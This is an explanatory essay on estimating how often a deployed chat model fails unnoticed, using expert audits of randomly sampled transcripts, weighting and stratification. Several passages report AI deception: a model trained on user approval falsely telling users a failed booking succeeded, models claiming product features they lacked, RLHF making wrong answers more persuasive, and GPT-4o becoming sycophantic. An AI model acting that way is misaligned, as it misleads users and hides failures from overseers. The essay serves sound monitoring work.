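# Estimating the rate of undetected AI model failures by expert audit of real conversations

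## Why complaints cannot tell us how often a model fails

A chat service such as ChatGPT gives the public access to a large language model, a program trained on text to write text. Some of what the model writes is wrong, unsafe or useless to the person who asked, and the company running the service would like to know how much. The easiest evidence to collect comes from users, who press a thumbs-down button or write in to complain. But the number of complaints is a poor guide to the number of failures, because users leave an unknown share of failures unreported. In an expert audit, people who know the subject grade a random sample of real conversations, and the company compares their verdicts with what users reported to estimate that share.

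### The basic terms

A *deployment transcript* is the stored record of a real user's exchange with a released model. It includes any tool calls, which are the commands a model uses to do things like run a search or book a flight. The user often never sees these commands.

A *failure* is a response that breaks a stated standard of correctness, safety or fitness for the user's purpose, whether or not anyone noticed. A failure rate means very little without its standard. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 narrow kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. One was "calculator hacking", which Sheahan and Carroll (2026) describe in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* as superficial use of the search tool as if it were a calculator. It occurred at a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 with GPT-5.4, and probably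 few users noticed it. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used a far broader standard, which includes answers that miss what the user wanted, and found a failure in 63% of 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Better models account for part of that gap (in a smaller test by the same standard, recent models failed less than 10% of the time), but much of the rest must come from the broader standard. Both projects used a *model judge*, a language model that grades transcripts, and experts did not read most of the transcripts.

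A *user flag* is any explicit signal from a user that a response was bad, such as a thumbs-down, a complaint or a report. A *hidden failure* is a failure that no user flagged. Potts and Sudhof use a similar term, invisible failure, for one where the user gave no overt indication of a problem. They look for that indication in the text of the conversation, so a failure that a user marked with a thumbs-down but gave no sign of in the text would be invisible but not hidden.

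In an *expert audit*, people qualified in the subject re-grade sampled transcripts without seeing the user flags. The flags are hidden because a pharmacist who knows that somebody complained about a dosage answer will look harder for the mistake, and the audit's results would then partly depend on the complaints. The *sampling rate*, written ψ, is the known probability that a transcript enters the audit.

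### Two unknowns behind one count

Suppose for a moment that users only ever flag responses that really are failures. Then

flags = failures × reporting fraction

where the *reporting fraction* is the share of all failures that users flagged. The company can count the left-hand side. It knows neither factor on the right, and any number of pairs give the same product. A month with 600 flags might have had 1,200 failures, half of them reported, or 60,000 failures with one in a hundred reported.

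Complaints also don't show whether a model is getting better or worse, because the fraction of failures that users report can change. For example, a small service might have 3,000 failures in March, of which users flag a fifth, or 600. In April the flags drop to 450. Failures fell by a quarter, to 2,250, if users still flagged a fifth of them, but rose by half, to 4,500, if users flagged only a tenth.

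We could interpret the trend in complaints if users reported a constant fraction of failures, but many things can change that fraction. In *Feedback by Design* (2026), inexperienced users who had given up on unsatisfactory answers told interviewers that they had not known of any way to give feedback. A more prominent feedback button could therefore raise the number of complaints even if the model stayed the same. The number could fall if many new customers knew less about what they were asking, or if a change in the model made its failures harder to spot.

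That last possibility is realistic because developers train chat models partly on human approval. People rate answers, and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. When a rater cannot tell a right answer from one that only looks right, both get the same reward, so training can produce errors that look right to the person rating them.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the approval of simulated users who wanted to book a ticket. The booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give negative feedback if the model mentioned the error, and during training the model began to say that the booking had gone through. A real traveller would eventually find out, but only after giving positive feedback. Failures rose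 and the reporting fraction fell, so complaint counts would have shown an improvement.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found a related effect in a simulated shop, again with small models. When a Llama model had information that a product lacked the feature a customer wanted, it claimed the product had the feature 11.8% of the time before training for user satisfaction and 67.9% of the time afterwards.

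Evidence from real human raters is weaker. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that evaluators working under time limits accepted more of a model's answers after it was trained on human approval (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), although the answers were hardly more often correct. But *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) checked the code and found that the stories in the reading-comprehension task were missing so much text that about 86–88% of the examples no longer had enough information to answer the question. With this fixed and a newer model used, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. The critique fixed only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation, and it accepts that optimising for feedback creates an incentive to mislead.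 The mechanism is therefore credible, but the size of its effect in ordinary training is unknown.

Users' approval has also misled a developer about a real product. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company prepared an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as one of the training signals. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the users' response and launched the update, then began withdrawing it within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The testers gave impressions and did not grade a random sample, so this was not an expert audit and produced no failure rate.

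### What drug regulators already accept

Medicine has the same difficulty with side effects. The FDA, the American drug regulator, collects reports of harm from companies, health workers and patients, and publishes them on a dashboard. Visitors must first acknowledge a warning that the reports alone cannot establish how often events occur, whether the rate is changing, or which of two products has the higher rate (quoted by the Association of Immunization Managers in *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*). Elsewhere in the disclaimer, the FDA attributes this to potential under-reporting and a lack of information about how often people use the product (quoted by the law firm Reed Smith).

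The FDA still values the reports because a cluster of them can point to a risk that nobody knew about. User flags can do the same for a model. For example, fifty complaints about the same invented court case are worth reading whatever the reporting fraction is.

A company that runs a chat service is better placed than the FDA because it knows how many conversations took place, so it only has to account for under-reporting. If it has kept the transcripts, it also has a record of the conversations in which nobody complained, whereas a regulator has no record of patients who felt ill and told no one. *Empirical estimation of under-reporting in the U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (2017) had to use outside figures to study under-reporting of drug reactions. It divided the reports by estimates of how much patients used each group of drugs, and compared the results with the rates expected for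 known reactions. A newly released model has no established failure rate to compare against, but as Sheahan and Carroll point out, developers can sample their own production conversations and check how often different failures occur, which outsiders generally cannot.

### Four quantities that people confuse

Users do sometimes flag good answers. Someone may dislike a correct diagnosis, or resent a refusal that was quite proper. So the simplifying assumption has to go, and every transcript in a given month then falls into one of four groups. Write *a* for the number of failures that users flagged, *b* for the flagged transcripts that contain no failure, *c* for the hidden failures and *d* for everything else. The quantities that matter are these:

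| Quantity | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*) | the share of all transcripts that contain a failure |
| Number of hidden failures | *c* | a count, which grows with traffic |
| Reporting fraction | *a* / (*a* + *c*) | the share of all failures that users flagged |
| Flag precision | *a* / (*a* + *b*) | the share of flagged transcripts that experts confirm as failures |

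The reporting fraction and flag precision have the same numerator, and it is easy to take one for the other. When OpenAI remarked that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong", that was a claim about flag precision. It could be perfectly true of a service whose users flag one failure in a thousand. A team that reads through its flagged conversations and finds most of the complaints justified has learned about *b*. It has learned nothing about *c*. (Readers who know medical testing will recognise the reporting fraction as the sensitivity of user flags, and flag precision as their positive predictive value.)

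With false alarms allowed, the equation from before becomes

flags × flag precision = failures × reporting fraction

since both sides are equal to *a*. Reading the flagged transcripts settles the left-hand side, and the two unknowns on the right remain.

People also mistake the share of failures that stay hidden for the failure rate. Potts and Sudhof found that 79% of failures were invisible, but these invisible failures made up about 49% of all the conversations in their sample. The gap between the two percentages would be much wider for a model that seldom failed.

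The number of hidden failures, *c*, can change even when the model's failure rate does not. If traffic doubles, *c* also doubles, other things being equal, and if users are persuaded to flag more failures, *c* shrinks.

### An invented example

This example and its numbers are invented. A chat service has 1,000,000 conversations in a month, and users flag 10,000 of them. The company draws 2,000 transcripts at random from all the month's conversations, so ψ is 0.002. Experts grade them without knowing which ones users flagged. To keep the counting simple, a transcript with any failed response counts as one failure, and a flag on that transcript counts as a flag on the failure.

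| | Experts found a failure | Experts found no failure | Audited in all | Not audited | Whole month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user flagged it | 12 | 8 | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |
| No user flagged it | 88 | 1,892 | 1,980 | 988,020 | 990,000 |
| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

Real figures would be less neat than these. Users flagged one conversation in a hundred, so a random sample of 2,000 should include about 20 flagged transcripts, but it would only occasionally include exactly 20.

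The table has two cells for transcripts that no expert has read. One holds 9,980 flagged transcripts. The company has a list of these, and with enough money it could have experts read them all and count exactly how many of the month's flags were justified. The other cell holds the 988,020 transcripts that no user flagged. Nobody has a list of the failures among them, which look like any other conversation in the log, and nobody observes how many there are. Reading more complaints would not help to find that number. The 88 failures that experts found in unflagged transcripts make an estimate possible, because the experts read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts.

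## What users flag and what they let pass

Several things have to happen before a failure turns into a user flag. The user must notice that something is wrong, blame the model for it, think it worth reporting, and find a way to report it. A failure that drops out at any of these steps stays hidden, so the reporting fraction is a product of four shares:

reporting fraction = noticed × blamed on the model × judged worth reporting × actually reported

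Each share is measured among the failures that passed the previous step. In a made-up example, users notice 40% of failures, blame the model for 80% of those, think 10% of the remainder are worth reporting, and find the report button for 70% of those. They then flag about 2.2% of all failures. Even if a bigger button raised the last share to 100%, users would still flag only 3.2%.

### Where each kind of failure drops out

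Users tend not to notice factual errors, because people often ask questions when they don't know the answer. They also tend to miss errors in tool calls that they can't see, and omissions such as a missing warning, because there is nothing on the screen to object to. Some of these failures become apparent later, long after the conversation has ended.

Other failures go unreported because the user blames something else. A programmer whose code crashes may suspect the rest of the project, and someone who gets a vague answer may think their question was vague. People also make the opposite mistake and blame the model for a correct answer they did not understand. This lowers flag precision but does not change the reporting fraction.

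At the third step, users leave small failures unreported because asking again is quicker than complaining. They also leave out failures that they wanted. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that prompts whose answers drew positive feedback were slightly lower in quality and more toxic than randomly chosen prompts. In one of its examples, a user responds with approval after a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safety training, has worked. The answer was a failure by a safety standard, but this user is very unlikely to report it.

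Some people don't take the final step because they don't know they can give feedback, like the inexperienced users in *Feedback by Design*. Others may be unable to because they see the model's work in a spreadsheet or an email that has no feedback button.

Many users who get through the first two steps type their complaint into the chat. "No, the meeting is on Tuesday" is an explicit signal that a response was bad, so it counts as a user flag under the definition used here. But a company that counts only button presses will miss it.

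### How often users give feedback

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) gives figures for both routes. The researchers studied logs from March to May 2025 of Cider Chat, a programming assistant that Google's own developers use. Their sample covered about 6,300 conversations from 372 developers, each of whom had made more than ten requests. The developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 200 turns, or 0.6% of all turns, and about 2% of conversations contained such a rating. Nam and colleagues attribute the low rate to developers' lack of motivation to interrupt their work.

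They then had a language model judge the sentiment of what the developers typed. It labelled about 7% of turns negative and 1% positive, so the text provided a signal more than 13 times as often as the buttons did. When two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, they agreed with 85% of the negative labels and 69% of the positive ones. An annoyed message is still weaker evidence than a thumbs-down, and neither proves that the answer was wrong.

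Negative messages outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one. Nam and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because a correction gets the user a better answer, while praise usually doesn't.

The share of conversations that users rate limits how many failures the rating buttons can catch. If users rate 2% of conversations, and we assume that 10% of conversations contain a failure, the buttons can catch at most one failure in five, and only if every rating is a justified thumbs-down.

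Users also decide for themselves whether to give ratings, and the mix of people who do can change. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study of rated conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) point out that as models improve, users may complain less about basic mistakes, so other problems would make up a larger share of the feedback even if they had not become more common.

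### Failures with no complaint in the text

The largest attempt to count what users let pass is the one by Potts and Sudhof. Their material was WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, whose users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats with identifying details removed. Potts and Sudhof took the English conversations, dropped immediate refusals and chats marked as adversarial or explicit, and drew 100,000 of the rest at random. Claude Opus 4.6 then labelled them:

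| Label | Conversations | Share of failures | What the label means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible failure | 49,368 | 79% | the user did not react to the problem |
| Visible failure | 7,632 | 12% | the user corrected the model, complained, or asked again |
| Mixed | 5,557 | 9% | the user reacted to some problems and missed others |
| All failures | 62,557 | 100% | |

The labelling had two stages. First, three models tagged each conversation turn by turn for any of 63 signals, 50 about the AI (such as "factual error") and 13 about the user (such as "user corrects AI"). Then a model used a short report of these tags, without the conversation itself, to classify whether there had been a failure and, if so, which type.

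Potts and Sudhof chose this method because two models, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, agreed most often when using it. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. On 10,000 conversations, kappa was 0.62 when the models read the transcripts directly, 0.77 when they had both transcript and report, and 0.84 when they had the report alone. Raw agreement was 86%, 91% and 94%, respectively.

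These figures are less reassuring than they look. Two graders who read the same short summary will agree more than two who read the whole conversation, and any mistake in the summary will mislead both. Agreement was weaker on the tags under the summary, with a kappa of 0.49 for "factual error" and 0.46 for "false confidence", against 0.70 for "user corrects AI". So the models were better at recognising a user's complaint than at recognising the mistakes the study set out to count, those nobody had complained about. The 94% also seems to be calculated by treating each of the four possible labels (the three types of failure, and no failure) as a separate yes-or-no decision. If so, two models that gave a conversation different labels still counted as agreeing on the other two labels, and they reached different verdicts on about 12% of conversations. The same calculation gives 28% for the models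 that read the transcripts directly.

The models could agree on a case and still be wrong. Potts and Sudhof each reviewed 100 transcripts by hand to work out their categories, and they supervised the models that refined the guidelines. But no panel of subject experts graded the sample, and the researchers found that checking a single transcript properly could take extensive research.

The labels don't account for the buttons, but the main problem with calling failures "invisible" is that 63% of the conversations consist of one user message and one answer. These users never wrote again, so a failure in such a conversation is invisible almost by definition. The invisible share of failures is 79% across all conversations and 50% among the longer ones.

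The most common pattern among the invisible failures was the "walkaway", in which the user leaves without getting what they came for and without saying so. Satisfied users also often leave without comment, so the labeller has to tell the two apart by judging the answer. When Opus and GPT-5.4 read the transcripts directly, their agreement on this label was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.16).

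A company should probably treat 50% as the safer starting estimate of the share of failures its complaints miss. That could be too low, because Potts and Sudhof counted a failure as visible even if the user merely restated the request, which few companies would log as a complaint. Counting button presses would lower the estimate, but not by much if users rate only about 2% of conversations.

The models in WildChat are now old, so Potts and Sudhof had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message prompts: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10%, and the great majority of the remaining failures were still invisible. The fall is probably real, but its size is uncertain because Opus 4.6 was now grading its own answers and those of models about as good as itself, and it may miss mistakes it would also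 make. The high share of invisible failures is almost no evidence about users, because no user saw the new answers and so nobody could have complained about them.

Of the ten most common subjects, software development had the strongest association with visible failures. Users who ask for code often see it fail, and they often know enough to object.

### Star ratings and medical chatbots

Medicine should be near the other extreme, since most patients cannot check medical advice. Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026), in *Do No Harm?*, studied medical GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that anyone can publish in OpenAI's online store. They found 6,233 medical GPTs in January 2026, of which 90.81% had no user ratings. They tested 1,500, including the 1,000 most used. Each GPT received a clinical scenario from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, and answered it five times.

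For the 1,000 most used GPTs, the researchers compared the reviews with four automatic scores for hallucination (confident statements that are false or made up) and found almost no correlation (−0.045 to 0.073). The number of positive reviews, however, rose almost exactly in line with the number of conversations (a correlation of 0.9999), so a count of reviews measured how much a GPT was used.

Ogundoyin and colleagues conclude that user feedback reflects activity and not accuracy. Their scores support only part of that conclusion. A language model gave the score for factual accuracy, and a second score estimates how well the wording fits a reference text. The other two measure how much the five answers differ in meaning and how similar the texts are, so a GPT that gives the same wrong answer five times will score well on both. The scores also depend on a single scenario, which leaves a lot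 of random error, and that error pushes a correlation towards zero even if users do prefer the more accurate GPTs.

The star ratings also vary too little to show much correlation. Of the 573 rated GPTs, 536 averaged four stars or more. Users were also rating a whole GPT on their own questions, not the answers that the researchers scored. The study gives good reason not to choose a medical GPT by its reviews, but it cannot be used to estimate how often patients notice that an answer they read is false.

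### Why flags miss the persuasive errors

Training on human approval makes this worse, and a model doesn't have to learn any trickery for it to happen. Raters mark down the errors they can see, so training removes those errors first. The errors that survive are the ones that people like the raters fail to spot, and most users are people like the raters. In this invented example, users flag 20% of the obvious errors and 2% of the persuasive ones, and training removes four-fifths of the obvious ones:

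| | Failures before | Flags before | Failures after | Flags after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 600 | 120 | 120 | 24 |
| Persuasive errors | 400 | 8 | 400 | 8 |
| Total | 1,000 | 128 | 520 | 32 |

Flags fall by 75% but failures fall by only 48%, so the model has improved, but by much less than the drop in flags suggests. The fraction of failures that users report has fallen from 12.8% to about 6%.

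Wen and colleagues (2024) tested for a stronger effect, in which training makes a model's wrong answers more convincing. They hired 35 people to judge answers about a long story, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge computer programs, with ten minutes for each. Both models were small, with about 7 billion parameters. In one of two versions of the story test, evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% after, counting only questions the model got wrong both times. For programs, the rise was 18.3 percentage points. The trained models had picked out evidence from the story or invented it, and had written faulty programs that still passed the simple tests evaluators tried. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments, so they had more incentive to judge well than ordinary users do.

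The later critique on ICLR Blogposts undermines the claim that ordinary training did this. Besides the shortened stories, it found that the reward model, the program that stands in for human raters during training, was not given the story at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The original team told the critics that this was deliberate, because human evaluators also work with limited information, but had not mentioned it in their paper. When the critics ran their own test, they found no sign that a newer model gamed the reward, even with the missing text left out again.

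So the experiment is poor evidence about how often normal training produces persuasive errors. I think its result about people is more reliable, because the evaluators accepted more of the wrong answers, whatever made the models write as they did.

Ratings from real users offer some evidence that people can only flag failures they have noticed. Sharma and colleagues had a model classify more than 500,000 rated Claude conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. A few contained signs that the user had come to believe something false because of the conversation, and these received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Conversations with signs that a user had acted on the model's advice against their own values, for example by sending a message it had drafted, scored well below average, and these users often expressed regret. The contrast is partly a result of the method, because the classifier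 identified the second group largely by the user's regret, and users who express regret are already unhappy.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a recent preference model, which scores answers by how much people would like them. They used 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit replies that, for example, confirm a baseless belief or make a personal decision for the user. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers did not make such replies much more or less common.

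### What users catch and machines miss

Users can still catch failures that automatic checks miss. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes a personal assistant built on language models that ran about 40 scheduled jobs and sent the results to its owner's phone. The system had 4,286 software tests and 827 automatic checks, but in 22 incidents it failed while these showed nothing wrong. A person discovered roughly 70% of these failures by reading the output. In one incident, error messages leaked into the material for a nightly summary, and a model turned them into a confident report of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

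The study is small, however, covering one system, one operator and eight weeks. The human was Wu, who had designed the system, knew what its output should look like, and set aside half an hour a week to read it critically, which few customers of a chat service do. Wu and an AI assistant classified the incidents without an independent check. The tests scored close to zero partly because the collection left out any failure that a test caught. The "audits" that missed these failures were also automatic checks, so the study does not compare users with experts.

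The 70% is also a share of only the failures that somebody eventually found, which took from 13 hours to 60 days. Wu acknowledges that the collection omits failures nobody has found yet. A reporting fraction has to include those failures in its denominator, so the 70% cannot serve as one.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) offers better evidence that users notice things that models don't detect. The researchers collected 1,000 cases from real chats in which a user had criticized an answer, then asked two models to improve the answer, with and without the criticism. The larger model addressed the user's point 89% of the time when given the criticism and 70% of the time without it. The smaller model did so 53% and 26% of the time. A model judged whether the point had been addressed, and on these real chats it agreed only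 weakly with a human checker (a kappa of 0.24).

For a cleaner test, Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in good answers, for example by deleting the condition from a database command so that it would erase every user account instead of only the inactive ones. The larger model repaired 95.6% of these errors with feedback and 86.3% without. The judge agreed well with humans here (0.81). However, the feedback came from a model that had the exact location of each error, so feedback from real users would help less.

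A filtering model classified only 47.9% of real criticism as applicable to everyone who asked the same question. Much of the rest expressed personal taste or added a requirement, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A company that counted every critical message as a failure would have poor flag precision.

The researchers then took the cases where only the answer written with the user's criticism had fixed the problem, and asked a strong model judge which answer was better. In the real chats, it chose the fixed answer only 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. These percentages are rough, because the same judge model had decided which answers counted as fixed, and humans often disagreed with it on the real chats. On the planted errors, where the labels were more reliable, it still failed to prefer the larger model's fixed answer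 in 45% of cases. A company that relied on such a judge instead of its users would miss some of the failures that users catch.

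## Drawing a sample of real conversations for experts

Users and model judges both miss failures, so a company also needs experts, who can read perhaps a few thousand conversations out of a million. The company can still learn about the rest if it picks those few thousand at random, but it first has to decide which set of conversations to sample from.

### Who is missing from the list

A *sampling frame* is the list from which a sample is drawn. For a chat service, this is the log of deployment transcripts, and an audit's results apply only to the conversations in it. The log may lack conversations that users deleted, and auditors may be unable to read some of the others for privacy reasons. Users who delete their conversations may ask about more sensitive things than other users do, and the model's failures in those conversations may be different. Auditing more of the remaining transcripts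 would not reveal this difference.

A list can shrink a long way before anyone samples from it. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that checks a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible errors. Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, recorded 87,931 visits between 30 January and 18 April 2025. The researchers left out 40% of them, mostly because they were of a kind where clinicians write few notes, such as buying medicine over the counter. That left 52,409 visits, and in 40,745 of these the patient had agreed to research use of their records. After the researchers dropped visits handled by clinicians both with and without the tool, they had 39,579, or 45% of the original number. (The abstract gives 39,849, but the paper's two groups, of 20,589 and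 18,990 visits, add up to 39,579.)

Leaving out over-the-counter sales only narrows the question. Losing the patients who did not consent is a bigger problem, because they made up 22% of the visits the researchers wanted to study and nobody knows whether their care differed.

### Replies, conversations, tasks and users

The company also has to decide whether to count failures by reply, by conversation or by user. If 1% of replies fail independently, almost 10% of ten-reply conversations contain a failure. If 5% of conversations contain a failure, again independently, 64% of people who have twenty conversations in a month will meet at least one. Any of these rates could describe a model fairly, but comparing a rate per reply with a rate per conversation would be misleading.

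The best unit to sample depends on what the company wants to compare. A thumbs-down usually applies to a single reply, so sampling replies makes comparison with user flags easiest, although an expert still has to read the earlier conversation to judge each one. For a model that books travel or edits files, the whole task may be a better unit, even if it spans several conversations. Counting users shows how many people encounter failures.

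*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of an earlier version of AI Consult, which clinicians called up by pressing a button. Some pressed it more than once in a visit, so the tool gave 1,880 responses in the 1,469 visits that experts reviewed. The experts graded only the first response in each visit, so the share of visits with at least one harmful response could be higher than the reported rate.

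### The period, and when to draw

A month of transcripts is more useful than a day's because people ask different things at weekends, but a long period may include a model update and so mix two failure rates. The weeks after a launch are also unusual. Korom and colleagues separated the first month, when Penda was still adjusting the tool, from the following seven weeks. Clinicians with the tool made 4% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it in the first month, a difference that chance could explain, and 13% fewer in the later period. Clinicians gave a thumbs-down to about 13% of the responses they rated in the first two weeks, and to between 4% and 7% in later weeks.

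The company should draw the sample only after users have had time to complain. Lyles, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics*, recommend the same order for estimating how many people in a place such as a retirement home have a disease. Residents first volunteer for testing, and the researchers test a random sample after voluntary testing has closed, so that the draw cannot influence who volunteers.

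Users of a chat service don't know that the company has sampled their conversation, so the sampling is less likely to affect whether they complain about an answer. That risk returns if the company acts on what the experts find. For example, if an auditor spots a dangerous dosage and the company warns the user, the user may complain about an answer they would otherwise have accepted.

Another, simpler reason to wait is that users may take time to discover a failure. Someone who gets bad tax advice in March may not find out until April. If the company compares flags and expert verdicts too early, it will count this as a hidden failure even though the user later reports it. The company could, for example, allow 30 days after each conversation, so the March sample would be ready to draw on 1 May. The drawback is that users go on deleting conversations in the meantime.

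### What 2,000 random transcripts can tell us

In a simple random sample, every transcript is equally likely to be chosen. A company can draw such a sample by giving each transcript a random number and taking the 2,000 with the lowest numbers.

In the invented example from earlier, experts found failures in 100 of 2,000 transcripts, drawn from a month of 1,000,000. The estimated failure rate is

p̂ = 100 / 2,000 = 5%

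Another random sample would have given a slightly different answer. The *standard error* measures how much such estimates typically vary from sample to sample:

standard error = √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n) = √(0.05 × 0.95 / 2,000) ≈ 0.49 percentage points

About 95% of samples give an estimate within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, so the company can report 5%, plus or minus about 1 percentage point. Over the whole month, that is about 50,000 failures, plus or minus 9,600. The company would have to audit four times as many transcripts to halve the uncertainty.

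The size of the service hardly affects the precision of the estimate unless the sample is a large share of its conversations. The standard error should be multiplied by about √(1 − n/N), where n is the number of transcripts sampled and N is the number on the list. This correction lowers the standard error by 0.1% for a sample of 2,000 from a million transcripts, and by about 30% for a sample of 2,000 from 4,000.

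The plus-or-minus formula works badly when there are few transcripts or few failures. *Position* (2025), a paper about tests of language models, argues against using it with fewer than a few hundred data points. In the example, experts confirmed 12 of the 20 flagged transcripts. The plus-or-minus formula gives a flag precision between 39% and 81%, while the Wilson interval, which is more reliable for small samples, gives 39% to 78%. Both intervals are so wide that the company knows very little about its flag precision.

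### Several conversations from the same user

Sampling people is sometimes easier than sampling conversations. Suppose the company picks 400 users at random and audits five conversations from each. It still pays for 2,000 audits, but conversations from the same person tend to resemble one another. Someone who asks about an obscure programming language may get five bad answers for the same reason, and after auditing the first four, the company learns little from the fifth.

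The *design effect* measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of audited conversations per user, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the outcomes of two conversations from the same user. ρ is 0 if those outcomes are no more alike than outcomes from different users, and 1 if they are always the same. With five conversations per user and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1.8. The 2,000 transcripts then give the same precision as about 1,110 independent ones (2,000 / 1.8), and the margin of error grows from 1 point to 1.3.

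The company avoids this loss if it draws conversations directly from the full list and only wants to estimate that month's failure rate. The simple formula then holds even if some users appear several times. The loss returns if the company wants to generalise to other users, because much of the sample may come from a few heavy users.

A small correlation can matter when each person has many conversations. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, expected about 90 patients per clinician when they planned a later randomised trial of AI Consult, and they allowed for a design effect of 1.5. That implies a ρ of only about 0.006. If ρ had been 0.2, the design effect would have been almost 19.

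Repetition causes the same problem in laboratory tests, where researchers may ask a model each question several times. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing models, cites Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) as finding that standard errors can be more than three times as large as those usually reported once they account for repetition. If the standard error is three times as large, the sample gives only as much precision as an independent sample one-ninth its size.

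### Giving some transcripts a better chance

If the company wants more of some kinds of conversation than a simple random sample would provide, it can divide the list into groups, called *strata*, and draw a separate random sample from each. The sampling rate ψ then differs between strata, and the company has to correct for this when it combines the results.

For example, an audit might sample 1,000 of the 10,000 flagged transcripts and 1,000 of the 990,000 unflagged ones. At the failure rates in the example, experts would find about 600 failures in the flagged sample and 44 in the unflagged sample. That is 644 out of 2,000, or 32%, which is far too high as an estimate for all traffic because half of the sampled transcripts were flagged, compared with 1% of all transcripts.

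To correct it, the company multiplies each failure by 1/ψ, its *inverse-probability weight*. One flagged transcript in 10 entered the audit, so each stands for 10. One unflagged transcript in 990 did, so each stands for 990:

600 × 10 + 44 × 990 = 49,560 failures, or about 5%

The same weights work when the company samples users and takes one conversation from each. If a user had 500 conversations, each of them is 500 times less likely to enter the audit than the conversation of a user who had only one, so it needs 500 times the weight.

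The estimate is right, but its margin of error is about 1.3 points, compared with 1 point for a simple random sample of the same size, because the even split put half of the company's budget into 1% of the traffic. If every audit costs the same, the most precise estimate of the overall failure rate comes from dividing the audits among the strata in proportion to N × √(p(1 − p)), where N is the size of the stratum and p its failure rate. This method, called Neyman allocation, gives more audits to strata that are larger or have failure rates closer to 50%.

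| | Transcripts (N) | Failure rate (p) | √(p(1 − p)) | N × √(p(1 − p)) | Audits out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 60% | 0.490 | 4,900 | 47 |
| Unflagged | 990,000 | 4.4% | 0.206 | 204,000 | 1,953 |

So only about 47 of the 2,000 audits should go to flagged transcripts. A simple random sample would include about 20, and raising that to 47 reduces the margin of error only from 0.96 points to 0.92. User flags make poor strata for this purpose because 88% of the failures in the example are in the unflagged group.

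Strata help much more when most of the failures are concentrated in a small part of the traffic. Suppose a tenth of conversations used a particular tool and 41% of those failed, while only 1% of the others did. The overall failure rate would still be 5%, but the best split of 2,000 audits between the two groups would be as precise as a simple random sample of about 4,900. To choose that split, the company needs rough estimates of the two failure rates, which a small pilot audit can provide. If these estimates are wrong, the weighted estimate of the overall rate is still unbiased but less precise.

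The best split also depends on what the company wants to estimate. It would need about 370 flagged transcripts to estimate flag precision to within 5 percentage points, and it may well decide they are worth the extra money.

### Reading only the complaints

If a team reads only the transcripts that users flagged, ψ is zero for all the others. Weighting cannot correct for this, because the unflagged transcripts would need a weight of 1/0, which is undefined.

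The Nairobi data show how much a team could miss by reading only flagged cases. AI Consult rated each part of a visit red, yellow or green, and physicians later graded a random sample of all visits. They found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the tool's final rating for treatment was red, and in 34% of those where it was green. Reviewers who read only the red cases would have correctly concluded that the warnings were often justified, but they would have missed the errors in the green cases.

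The tool, not users, raised these alarms, but the sampling problem is the same. In the later trial, experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judged 42 of them (4.2%) unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. This rate is for red alerts and cannot be used as an estimate for all of the tool's output.

A company should still read its complaints to find out what is going wrong and fix it, because experts can find failures there by reading fewer transcripts. To collect 100 failures in the example, they would have to read about 170 flagged transcripts or 2,250 unflagged ones. Some complaints also need a quick answer, for instance when a user reports that the model gave dangerous medical advice.

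### Failures too rare for the sample

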